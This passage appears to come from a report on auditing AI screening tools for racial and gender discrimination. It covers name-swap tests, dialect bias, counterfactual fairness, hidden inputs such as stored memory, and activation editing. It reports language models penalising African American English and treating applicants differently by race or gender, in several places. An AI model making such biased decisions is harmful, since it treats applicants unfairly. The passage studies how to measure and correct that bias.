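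Test results also go out of date quickly. GPT-3.5, one of the five models in Keita and colleagues' study, is no longer available. The PNAS study tested a much more recent model, GPT 5.4, but by the time the paper appeared, most paying ChatGPT subscribers already had GPT-6 Sol.

The main limitation of the hiring and lending tests described here is that they used prompts the researchers wrote, rather than an employer's or bank's ordinary application form. A finished product adds its own instructions, a score cutoff, and sometimes a human reviewer. Some of the evidence on deployed tools, such as Bommasani and colleagues' study of pymetrics, comes from records of past decisions instead of swap tests, and the pymetrics tool scored games rather than text. DeepSeek's results in the table above depend on the prompt, so a company that builds a screening tool on the model would have to test the tool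 itself.

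## Does changing a name change only the protected attribute?

Most swap tests of language models change a name and treat any change in the decision as a response to race or sex. But a name also carries other information about a person, so the swap can change more than race or sex. The swap can also be incomplete, because the rest of the file may still reveal the applicant's original group.

### What else a name signals

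Mildred suggests an older woman than Madison does, and Mohammed suggests a religion as well as an origin. Class is especially hard to separate from race. In surveys, Americans tend to assume that people with typically Black or Hispanic names have less education and lower incomes. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered whether class could explain their results and found little evidence that employers inferred it from the names.

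Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, asked people which race they associated with different names. Respondents were less likely to read Jalen and Nia as Black than DaShawn and Tanisha. Jalen and Nia are more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers, while less educated Black mothers more often choose DaShawn and Tanisha. The names that signal race most clearly therefore also tend to signal a lower class, and an auditor who chooses other names to avoid the class signal may not signal race clearly enough.

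When names signal race weakly, a swap test underestimates discrimination. Suppose a system cuts an applicant's chances by 10 percentage points whenever it takes the applicant to be Black, but recognizes only 60% of the auditor's Black names. The measured gap is then 6 points, and the auditor needs nearly three times as many pairs to detect it. Human raters were less accurate at identifying the Black names in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), a study of Claude 2 by Tamkin and colleagues. They suggest this could partly explain the lower discrimination scores for Black people.

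Using few names is also risky. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested how models respond to startup founders from six origin groups, with 5,400 requests per run but only three names for each combination of gender and origin. One unusual name would therefore affect a third of the results for its combination, however many times the researchers repeated the test. ChatGPT supplied the names, and the researchers did not check how people perceived them. *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023) provides names that people have already rated.

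An auditor can also ask models what they infer from a name. *AgentFairBench* (2026) gave four models 30 names with no other information. All four identified the intended race every time. But one also rated 93% of the Black names as lower status, while Qwen, a Chinese model, rated none of them as lower status. The same response to a Black name could therefore reflect assumptions about class in the first model, but probably not in Qwen.

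To separate the effect of race from that of class, an auditor needs names that differ in only one of them. Suppose a system advances 60% of applicants with high-status names and 50% of those with low-status names, whatever their race. A test that compares a high-status White name with a low-status Black name finds a 10-point gap. If both names have the same perceived status, the gap disappears. Asking a model about the status of names can help the auditor choose them, but the answers don't show what drives its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that when a model links a surname to an elite university, this shows only an association.

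Names can also signal more than race and class. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, notes that they can signal region and when a family immigrated, and interprets its results as responses to everything a name signals rather than to race alone.

### When employers are less certain about one group

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman objected in 1993 that even names that signaled only race could produce a misleading gap. A résumé leaves out much that matters to an employer, such as reliability. Employers may believe that two groups are equally reliable on average but that one group varies more. *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (Neumark, 2012) explains that this difference alone can create the appearance of discrimination in either direction.

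Suppose an employer calls an applicant back with a probability equal to the chance that the applicant is good enough for the job:

P(callback) = Φ((x − c)/σ)

Here x is the quality visible in the file, c is the standard for the job, and σ is the spread of the qualities the employer can't see. The normal distribution function Φ converts the result into a probability. In the table, the weak file is one unit below the standard and the strong file is one unit above it.

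| Applicant | Weak file | Strong file |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, σ = 1 | 16% | 84% |
| Group B, σ = 2 | 31% | 69% |
| Group B, σ = 2, with half a unit deducted for being in group B | 23% | 60% |

In the second row, the employer applies the same standard to both groups. Yet a study would find a 15-point advantage for group B if it used only weak files, and for group A if it used only strong ones. In the third row, the employer penalizes group B, but a study of weak files would still find group B 7 points ahead.

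Neumark's solution is to send files of different quality and measure how strongly callbacks respond. Going from the weak file to the strong one moves group A by two standard deviations and group B by only one, so σ must be twice as large for group B. With σ for each group, the researcher can calculate how much the employer deducted, which is half a unit in the third row.

The calculation assumes that a better qualification adds the same amount to x in both groups. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, callbacks rose more with résumé quality for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones. Under Neumark's assumption, this suggests employers were less certain about the Black applicants. But the same pattern could appear if employers paid less attention to Black applicants' credentials, in which case the assumption would be false.

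The objection matters less to an auditor who only wants to know whether a decision depends on the protected attribute. If a system treats identical files differently because it rates one group as less predictable, its decisions depend on the attribute, and a swap test should detect this. However, the size and even the direction of the gap can depend on how strong the files are, so an auditor should include both weak and strong files and report their results separately.

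### When the attribute stays in the file

Suppose a system rejects every applicant it classifies as a woman. An auditor changes the name on a résumé from Emily to Greg, but the résumé still mentions a women's rowing team and a year of maternity leave. If the system infers sex from those details, it rejects both versions, so the flip rate is 0 even though the outcome depended on sex.

Schools, hobbies and wording can reveal a person's group. In the PNAS study, a program could usually identify an applicant's gender even after the researchers removed names and pronouns. Young and Matthews cite similar evidence that nine models with public weights picked up demographic identity from the prose of résumés without names. They also cite a study by Vohra and Ravikiran of hiring, lending and medical triage, in which only the names on the applications differed. None of its 36 planned comparisons remained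 significant after correction for multiple tests. This result is reassuring about names but doesn't show how the models would respond to other signals.

Dialect is the best-studied of these other signals. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English and in standard American English. Some of the texts were translations of each other. In one pair, the texts began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". None of the texts mentioned race.

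The models, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Given one text as the only evidence in a criminal trial, the models convicted these speakers 68.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for speakers of standard English. In a hypothetical murder case, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. But when asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive descriptions. Training with human feedback had improved these explicit descriptions without reducing the prejudice against the dialect.

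Newer models show the same prejudice. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The tweets in African American English got worse ratings, and the gap was larger when a model rated both versions together. A swap test that submits one application at a time may therefore underestimate the bias of a tool that ranks applicants against one another. Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect made the bias worse.

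Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested names and dialect on 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models answered yes-or-no questions about the people in short texts, such as whether a person was hireable. When only the name changed, all 19 models rated Black people as more hireable than White people, by 3.1 percentage points on average. When only the dialect changed, all 19 rated speakers of African American English as less hireable, by 30.5 points on average.

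An auditor who used only names would have concluded that these models slightly favored Black applicants. Törnberg suspects that developers trained the models to avoid the kind of bias that is easiest to test for. The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the study did not compare the models before and after training. The dialect test used only 15 pairs of self-introductions, and Törnberg wrote them to include many features of the dialect. A typical cover letter might therefore produce a much smaller gap.

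A penalty for dialect could reflect race or a preference for standard writing, which an employer might defend for some jobs. Hofmann and colleagues tested this by giving the models texts in Appalachian English and texts with random errors. They found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against nonstandard writing adequately explained the stereotypes.

### Letting the proxies change too

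An auditor could avoid leaving signals in the file by changing everything that would have been different if the applicant had belonged to another group. This is the idea behind counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. It requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how the protected attribute and other facts about a person produce the entries in the file. The test has four steps:

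1. Take an applicant from group a with file u.
2. Work out which background facts, such as talent or luck, could have produced that file. These are facts that the group does not affect.
3. Change the group to b, keep the background facts, and use the equations to produce a new file.
4. Check whether the system is equally likely to make each decision for the original and the new applicant.

As a formula:

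P(d if the group is a | a, u) = P(d if the group is b | a, u)

Both sides are about the same applicant, who really belongs to group a. An ordinary swap test skips the third step and keeps the original file.

Teuber and Beckert apply this definition to two of their loan programs, the score-only and mixed programs. They invent a causal model in which an applicant's score is their income, from 0 to 9, plus a rating for their postcode. People in age groups 6 to 9 live in areas rated from −1 to 5, and younger people live in areas rated from −3 to 3. The older groups therefore score two points higher on average.

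The score-only program, which requires a score of 8 from everyone, approves 40% of the older applicants and 21% of the younger ones. The mixed program requires an 8 from the older groups but only a 6 from the younger groups. This exactly offsets the advantage from the postcodes, so 40% of each group get a loan.

The table shows the fairness spread, which measures how often the group makes a difference, under three assumptions:

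| Program | Score unrelated to age | Postcode changes with age | Postcode stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Mixed | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The score-only program is fairer if scores are unrelated to age, but the mixed program is fairer if a change in age also changes the postcode. If someone decides that lenders may use postcodes, for example because a house secures the loan, the last column applies and the score-only program is again fairer.

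The result also depends on an assumption that can't be tested with any data, because each real person has only one age. In Teuber and Beckert's model, changing a person's age means drawing a new postcode at random from those available to the other age group. A second model could instead move the person's postcode rating by exactly two points. Both models give the same incomes, postcodes and scores for each age group. But under the second model, the spread falls from 0.23 to 0 for the mixed program and from 0.27 to 0.19 for the score-only program.

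Counterfactual fairness can even require a system to use the protected attribute. In another of Teuber and Beckert's examples, adapted from Kusner and colleagues, an insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more but can see only their gender and the power of their car's engine. The causal model is:

engine power = 3 × gender + 8 × aggressiveness

accident risk = 20 × aggressiveness

Gender is 0 or 1, and aggressiveness ranges from 0 to 1. The insurer wants to raise the premium for drivers whose risk is above 12, which means an aggressiveness above 0.6. Two drivers with an aggressiveness of 0.5 are both below this limit, but one has an engine power of 4 and the other has 7, purely because of gender. A rule that uses engine power alone, with a cutoff of about 5.6, raises the premium only for the second driver and has a fairness spread of 0.36. A rule that also uses gender can subtract the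 extra 3 points and recover each driver's aggressiveness, so it is counterfactually fair.

A swap test would give the opposite result for both rules. If the auditor changes the recorded gender and keeps the engine power at 7, the rule that uses only engine power makes the same decision. The rule that uses gender calculates an aggressiveness of 0.875 instead of 0.5 and raises the premium.

### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

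Some scholars reject the idea behind both tests. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race is not a separate trait that a researcher can switch while leaving the rest of a person unchanged. Society creates racial categories by treating people differently, so unequal schools, neighborhoods and policing are part of what race means. On this view, calling an act discriminatory both describes and condemns it, so it requires a moral theory of how people ought to treat one another, which a causal comparison cannot replace.

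Letting the proxies change does not fully answer the objection. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) observes that counterfactual fairness still treats race as a variable that can be switched at the top of a causal diagram. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that such diagrams leave out constitutive relations, in which a social fact is part of what a category is rather than one of its effects.

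The choice of what to hold fixed can decide a legal case. Suppose an employer fires a man for being married to a man. The employer would have kept a woman married to the same man, so by that comparison sex made the difference. But the employer would also have fired a woman married to a woman. The Supreme Court made the first comparison in *Bostock*. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, accepts that facts about the employee cannot settle which comparison is right. Someone has to decide whether sexual orientation is part of the category of sex and why the law protects that category.

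Several researchers have tried to make the causal question more precise. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying perceptions of race instead of race itself. An auditor can change what race an employer thinks an applicant is without imagining a different life for the applicant. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, treat race as a collection of elements, such as names, dialect and neighborhood. A researcher can change one element even when it isn't possible to change the whole bundle.

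Weinberger objects that neither account explains why auditors choose the names they do. Bertrand and Mullainathan selected names using birth records and a survey, and rejected Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not recognize them as typically Black. They wanted each name to signal race. Weinberger writes this as C → S → Y, where C is the category, S is the signal and Y is the outcome. The auditor changes S to what it would plausibly have been if C had been different. Similarly, a researcher cannot turn a forged painting into an original, but could list an original as a forgery and see whether buyers offer less.

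This account allows race to be a social construct, because a signal can be reliable whatever the category consists of. But Weinberger requires a convincing argument that the names differ only in what they reveal about race. A name that also signals class might not meet this condition.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived*, extend the objection to perceptions. Suppose a prosecutor reads identical files for a Black and a White defendant, neither of whom has been arrested before. If the prosecutor believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest, the clean record means something different for each defendant. It is more surprising for the Black defendant and may count more in that defendant's favor. If the prosecutor then charges White defendants more often, whether this is discrimination depends on whether prosecutors should take unequal policing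 into account.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore see the link between race and class as more than a flaw in the choice of names. If assumptions about class are part of how people perceive race, an auditor who matches names by class removes part of the effect of race. The auditor may have good reasons to do so, but they are moral or legal rather than statistical.

The four views support different conclusions from a swap test in which changing the name changed the decision:

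| What the swap changes | What the auditor can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A perception (Greiner and Rubin) | The perceived race affected the decision, if the name changed no other relevant perception | Whether earlier discrimination affected the applicant's qualifications |
| One element of race (Sen and Wasow) | This element affected the decision | Whether other elements, such as dialect, have the same effect |
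| A signal (Weinberger) | Race affected the decision, if the name reliably signals race and little else | Whether race also affected the outcome through qualifications |
| The meaning of the whole file (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann) | The name affected the decision, and this was discrimination if applicants with identical files deserve the same treatment | Whether identical treatment is fair |

On all four views, the auditor can say that the name changed the decision. A finding of no difference supports less, especially for Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who would ask whether the two applicants should have received the same decision. They do not dispute that experiments such as Bertrand and Mullainathan's reveal racial discrimination, but they think this conclusion depends on a moral premise as well as on the data. A law that requires employers to treat identical applications alike supplies such a premise,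 so a swap test can be evidence that an employer broke that law, even if critics are right that fairness sometimes requires something else.

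## What does a swap test miss when some inputs are hidden?

Even with well-chosen names, an auditor may test a system under conditions that few real users share. Besides the application, a screening tool can use the applicant's account history, notes stored from earlier conversations, the employer's standing instructions, documents it looks up, data the provider bought from other companies, or the applicant's device and location. These are all hidden inputs, the h in d = f(g, u, h, r), and every query has some value of h. If the auditor uses a new account on an office laptop, h includes an empty account history and the office's location.

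Cen and Alur argue that the results of querying an AI system are certain to reflect how it behaves in practice. This is true only if the auditor's queries carry the same hidden inputs as real users' requests, or if those inputs don't affect the system's outputs.

### New accounts and established accounts

Suppose the system is deterministic and the auditor's files are representative. Let F(h) be the flip rate for users with hidden inputs h, P(h) the share of real users who have those inputs, and Q(h) the share of the auditor's matched pairs that carry them. Then:

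flip rate for real users = Σ P(h) × F(h)

flip rate in the audit = Σ Q(h) × F(h)

The two rates are sure to agree only if Q matches P or if F is the same for every h.

Suppose changing the applicant's name never affects decisions for new accounts but flips 20% of them for established accounts. If 70% of applicants have established accounts, the flip rate for real applicants is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 0%, or 14%. An auditor who opens new accounts for the test will find a flip rate of 0%.

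More queries from new accounts won't help, but 20 pairs, each submitted through a different randomly chosen applicant's account, would have a 95% chance of including at least one flip. Testing with new accounts can also overstate the flip rate. If the name mattered only for new accounts, the auditor would find a rate of 20% when the rate for real users was 6%.

Hidden inputs can matter even without account history. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the companies' chat websites and through their APIs, which programmers use to connect to the models. They switched off memory and opened a fresh chat for every question, but accuracy was still 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs on average. On 200 questions about social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking did better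 than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but worse on the website.

The researchers then added approximate versions of the websites' system prompts to the API requests, which barely changed the size of the gaps. They could not confirm that the websites and APIs ran identical models, so part of the difference may come from the models. They also sent every request from one network. This kept location constant in their comparison, but an auditor who did the same would test only one location.

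### When the account reveals the applicant's group

An auditor who switches to established accounts can still miss discrimination if the account history reveals the applicant's group. Suppose a system ignores the name on the application and infers the applicant's sex from old messages:

| Name on the application | Account with a woman's history | Account with a man's history |
|---|---|---|
| Emily | Reject | Advance |
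| Greg | Reject | Advance |

The decision always changes when the account changes but never when only the name does, so the flip rate for names is 0 on both accounts. An auditor who sends both applications from one account sees only one column of the table. A similar problem arises when a résumé still mentions a women's rowing team after the auditor has changed the name, but with hidden inputs the auditor may be unable to see or edit the revealing text.

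*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tested three language models and found that all of them inferred users' demographic groups from stereotypical topics when the users had not stated their group. For some groups, the inference persisted even when the user had claimed a different identity at the start of the conversation. Likewise, changing the name on an application could fail to override what a model infers from an old account history.

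### OpenAI's test of stored names

ChatGPT can store a user's name and use it in later chats. In an early large test of a hidden input, OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) changed that stored name and compared the answers.

They collected 1.1 million distinct opening messages from ChatGPT users and generated new answers to them under different names. Each name signaled one of two genders and, in some comparisons, one of four racial or ethnic groups. The study covered six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, and 66 common tasks. GPT-4o judged whether each pair of answers reinforced a harmful stereotype, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. Chance could produce such a pair, so the researchers subtracted the rate of pairs with the opposite pattern.

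In a random sample of chats, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model, and it was highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate above 2% when asked to write a story, while the other models stayed below 1% on every task. The quality of answers did not differ significantly by gender or race. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with people's ratings for gender (correlation 0.86) but much less for comparisons between Hispanic and White names (0.34), so the findings on race are weaker.

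The effect of a name also depended on where ChatGPT stored it. In GPT-4o mini, harmful stereotypes were about twice as common when the name was in Memory, which ChatGPT can fill by itself, as when it was in Custom Instructions, which the user writes. An outside auditor could reproduce the Custom Instructions test through the API but could not exactly reproduce the Memory test.

The low rates cover only part of the information ChatGPT could have about a user. At the time, it had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. As Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, changing a name cannot detect bias that arises because groups write differently or ask about different things. In the Custom Instructions test, the profile contained only the name, so the results don't show how a name would affect responses when combined with months of stored information. The models are also more than two years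 old.

### What stored information changes

Later studies gave models more than a name. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) signaled a user's age, gender or race to seven models in six ways, and checked for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute. A name in the system prompt produced significant differences in only one combination, earlier conversations written by real people produced them in nine, and users stating the attribute in their own message produced them in 20.

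An auditor who changed only the stored name would therefore have missed most of the differences that appeared with real conversations. But the researchers used only five conversations per group and did not control their topics, so some of the nine differences may reflect the topics instead of the groups.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts to test medical, salary and legal advice from three models, including GPT-5.2. Names and conversation histories produced little or no average difference between Black and White users. A note in the style of a stored memory, such as "User is a Black male", often produced a difference. An auditor who finds no difference when swapping stored names therefore learns little about how a model treats an account whose memory states the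 user's race.

The size of these effects matters too. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reported that signs of identity in users' writing consistently influenced models' answers, for example by lowering the salaries they recommended for non-White applicants. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) repeated much of that test with three models and measured the size of the differences. Where groups differed significantly, the largest gap in recommended salary between any two groups averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. On yes-or-no questions, the largest gap was about 2.5 answers out of 50.

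Individual conversations had a far larger effect, changing the recommended salary by up to $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation, such as travel or a job search, predicted the advice better than the user's demographics did. When another model, Kimi K2.6, predicted seven characteristics of each user from one conversation, it did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency.

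These results are fairly reassuring about a single conversation, but a real account can contain much more. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without an explicit request. For 54% of the users, at least one entry contained information that European data protection law treats as especially sensitive, such as details about health. Such entries are closer to the direct statements in Tonneau and colleagues' test than to one old conversation about travel. GPT-4o did most of the classification and agreed with human reviewers 74% of the time, so these figures are approximate.

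Stored details about a person's circumstances can also affect a model's answers. Fang, Xu and colleagues (*The Personalization Trap*, 2025) gave 15 models identical emotional scenarios with different user profiles. Several of the stronger models interpreted the emotions more accurately for users with advantaged profiles.

### Building test accounts

One remedy is to give test accounts a history before the audit begins. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, did this to test whether ChatGPT's answers followed a user's political views. They first repeated their statements up to ten times, but ChatGPT stored nothing. They then discussed each topic at length. On one account, ChatGPT stored a view on abortion after eight messages. On another, it stored neither view after 20 messages against diversity programs and 10 expressing concern about vaccination, so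 the researchers told it directly to remember them.

The finished accounts got different answers on some questions, but they may also have differed in unintended ways. One account received answers in a different layout, possibly because OpenAI introduced a new style to accounts at different times. A difference between two accounts' answers is therefore weak evidence that their histories caused it.

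An auditor needs many accounts per group to average out such differences. Suppose recommended salaries have a standard deviation of $3,000 across accounts. Detecting a $360 gap between two groups with 80% power would take about 1,090 accounts in each group. Swapping the name within each account requires fewer accounts, but if memory is on, the first application may enter the history and affect the second. The auditor should restore the account to its original state between the two applications, or at least randomize which version goes first.

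Automation removes only part of the work. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of memory in five commercial assistants, used software to operate the ordinary websites because the APIs lacked long-term memory, but people still had to log in and complete security checks by hand. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) proposes letting AI agents run test accounts, because accounts that follow a fixed script vary less in their behavior than real people do. Even with varied accounts, an auditor needs to know how common each kind of account is among real users to get the right flip rate.

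### Borrowing real accounts

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste questions into their own accounts, which already had realistic histories. When asked to suggest companies the user might like, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the API but 35% of the time in real accounts.

The participants earned $12 an hour, and the researchers limited the survey to 13 questions because people dropped out of longer versions. Even so, only 800 of the 1,606 people who started it finished. Some people were reluctant to log in to a chatbot account, and their histories may differ from those of the people who stayed. A swap test would double each participant's work, because they would have to submit both versions of every file.

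Users can also donate their data instead of their time. The participants in Dash and colleagues' study used their legal right to a copy of their ChatGPT records and gave that copy to the researchers. Donated records show what h contains, but not what the system would have decided under another name. To find that out, someone has to load the history into the system and run the swap.

Donors are also few and unrepresentative. All 80 of these participants had at least 100 conversations with ChatGPT, which excludes new users. Of the 80, 58 were men and 21 were women. If each contributed one decision and about half the decisions were favorable, the margin of error on the gap between men's and women's favorable decision rates would be about 25 percentage points.

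### Help from the provider

The provider can run swaps on real requests with the users' actual histories in place. In the example with established accounts, this would reveal the 14% flip rate without anyone having to build or borrow an account. It would also cover inputs an outsider might never think of, such as purchased data.

The main problems are privacy and trust. OpenAI removed personal information from the messages in its study of names and could not publish them, so outsiders cannot repeat the study on the same data. An independent auditor could supervise the tests, but would need access to sensitive records or to the staff and software that handle them. The provider also has to change every stored signal of the applicant's group, because changing only the name would miss a system that infers sex from old messages.

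Less intrusively, the provider could disclose which inputs the system uses. Cen and Alur describe access to a model's "skeleton", its structure without the trained weights, which shows what inputs it expects and how its components connect. If account history is not an input and cannot affect any other input, tests on new accounts also apply to established ones. If it is an input, the auditor at least knows which accounts are missing from the test.

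Disclosing hidden inputs also helps an auditor testing a copy of a chatbot. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) warns that such an audit may not be meaningful if the auditor doesn't know the original's system prompt. But a list of disclosed inputs doesn't show how each one affects decisions, and the auditor has to trust that the list is complete.

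### Worst-case bounds

When some accounts remain out of reach, the auditor can report the full range of flip rates that the evidence allows. Let s be the share of real users whose kind of account the auditor has tested, and F the flip rate among them. At best, changing the name never matters for anyone else, and at worst it always does:

s × F ≤ flip rate for all users ≤ s × F + (1 − s)

The table applies this to the example in which the true rate is 14%, ignoring sampling error.

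| What the auditor knows | Lowest possible flip rate | Highest possible flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts, 30% of users, have no flips | 0% | 70% |
| The same, and history can affect only a quarter of established users' decisions | 0% | 17.5% |
| New accounts have no flips, and tested types of established account, 50% of users, have a flip rate of 20% | 10% | 30% |
| All types of account tested | 14% | 14% |

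The first row shows that the auditor learns little from new accounts alone. Even if the tests find no flips, the auditor can certify a flip rate below 1% only if the tests cover more than 99% of users.

The second row adds the assumption that the provider can prove account history changes a score by at most 5 points, and that the auditor can see the scores. An application more than 5 points from the cutoff under both names will then get the same decision for any established account. If only a quarter of applications are closer than that, the highest possible rate falls to 0.7 × 25%, or 17.5%.

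An auditor who wants to prove a violation needs only the lower bound. In the third row, the 10% minimum is evidence of discrimination, whatever happens on the remaining accounts. But to calculate that minimum, the auditor has to know how common the tested accounts are, and usually only the provider has those figures.

These bounds apply when the name changes and the account history stays the same. The system that rejects everyone with a woman's history has a flip rate of 0 on every account, so even a complete test of names would miss the discrimination. To detect it, the auditor has to compare accounts with different histories or look at past decisions for men and women, though past decisions would show the gap but not its cause.

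## What does access to the model's internals add?

An auditor who has a model's weights can read the numbers the model computes while making a decision and change them to see how that affects the decision. A useful first question is whether this hidden computation matters.

Imagine a hiring system that advances everyone who scores at least 60 on this formula:

score = t − 20 × max(0, g − y)

Here t is a test result out of 100, y is the applicant's experience in whole years, and g is 0 for group A and 1 for group B. For anyone with at least a year of experience, g − y is zero or negative, so the second term is zero and the score is t. The system reads every applicant's group, but the group does not affect these scores.

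### Does it matter if no decision changes?

If the employer considers only people with at least a year of experience, every possible matched pair gets the same decision. Noninterference permits this, as it permits the 360 points that Teuber and Beckert's hiring program subtracts and then adds back, because swapping the protected attribute would not change any applicant's decision in either case.

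But real auditors can't try every input, so they may miss a rare case in which the attribute matters. The inputs can also change after the audit. If the employer starts to consider new graduates, for whom y is 0, every graduate in group B loses 20 points. Those with test results from 60 to 79 fail, while otherwise identical graduates in group A advance. A swap test on the earlier applicants would have found a flip rate of 0 however many pairs it used, but someone who read the formula could have predicted the problem.

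Others object to the use of the attribute itself. Teuber and Beckert note that a program could count as unfair because its process uses a protected attribute, even if every group has the same approval rate. In their example the attribute still changes some individual decisions, so a swap test would detect it. On a stricter view, the hiring formula would be unfair even if no graduate ever applied. This view has some merit for a manager who looks up each applicant's race before deciding, because the habit is insulting and reveals an attitude. It is harder to say who is wronged by a term that always equals zero. A language model that reads a name will usually represent what the name signals, so a ban on any internal trace of race would rule out nearly all language models. For an audit, the practical reasons to look inside the model are stronger.

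### Hiring prompts with realistic details

The employer's instructions are among the inputs most likely to change after an audit. Karvonen and Marks tested how much these instructions matter in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They took 120 real résumés from information technology, dropped nine very long ones for most tests, and varied the name and pronouns to signal a Black or White man or woman. Models decided whether to interview each candidate.

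Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement on equal opportunity. In the simple version of the prompts, the models showed little or no bias. The realistic version added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page.

The table shows the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. The last column shows the gap after Karvonen and Marks edited the models' internal representations of race and gender.

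| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | +0.5 | +2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | +10.3 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | +0.5 | +3.8 | +0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | +1.9 | +11.6 | −0.6 |

The instructions against bias were the same in all three columns, and they failed once the prompt became more realistic. Their wording also had effects that would be hard to predict. Mistral's gap ranged from 4.1 to 14.9 points depending on the instruction.

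Commercial models behaved similarly. With Meta's details in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o favored Black candidates by 6.6 to 8.9 points on average. The average gaps fell below 4 points when the researchers asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before each answer, though this test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude Sonnet 4. The gaps rose to between 4.6 and 7.7 points when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

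Gender gaps were usually smaller and favored women. In one of the largest, GPT-4o chose 34.7% of the women and 21.6% of the men under the selective prompt with the short legal reminder. Gaps of similar size remained after the researchers deleted language about diversity, taken from Meta's careers page, that might have explained why the gaps favored women.

These results came from queries alone. Karvonen and Marks needed the models' internals only for the next step, which was to remove the gaps.

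### Editing what the model represents

At each layer, a language model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these numbers, so that moving along the direction makes the concept stronger or weaker. Karvonen and Marks used this to neutralize race and gender:

1. They ran each model on invented decision scenarios about people from different groups and averaged the activations for each group.
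2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, and rescaled the result, to get a direction u for race and another for gender.
3. They found b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
4. While the model screened résumés, they moved every activation v to the midpoint, at every layer and for every piece of text.

For a single direction, the edit is:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

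The product v · u is the activation's position along the direction. If White names average 1 on the race direction and Black names average 3, the edit sets every applicant's position to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

Karvonen and Marks report that the edit always reduced bias below 2.5%, which is true of the averages over the four instructions but not of every individual instruction. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B still interviewed women 5.4 percentage points more often than men under one instruction, and men 3.2 points more often than women under another. These figures are also net gaps, so some decisions may still have flipped in opposite directions and cancelled out.

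The edit had side effects too. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral but by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. With Meta's details, Gemma-3 12B had selected 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates for interviews. After the edit, it selected 67% of both. Correcting bias can't fully explain a rate higher than either group had before, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. The edit also made this model select more candidates overall, so an employer who used it would have to check the cutoff again.

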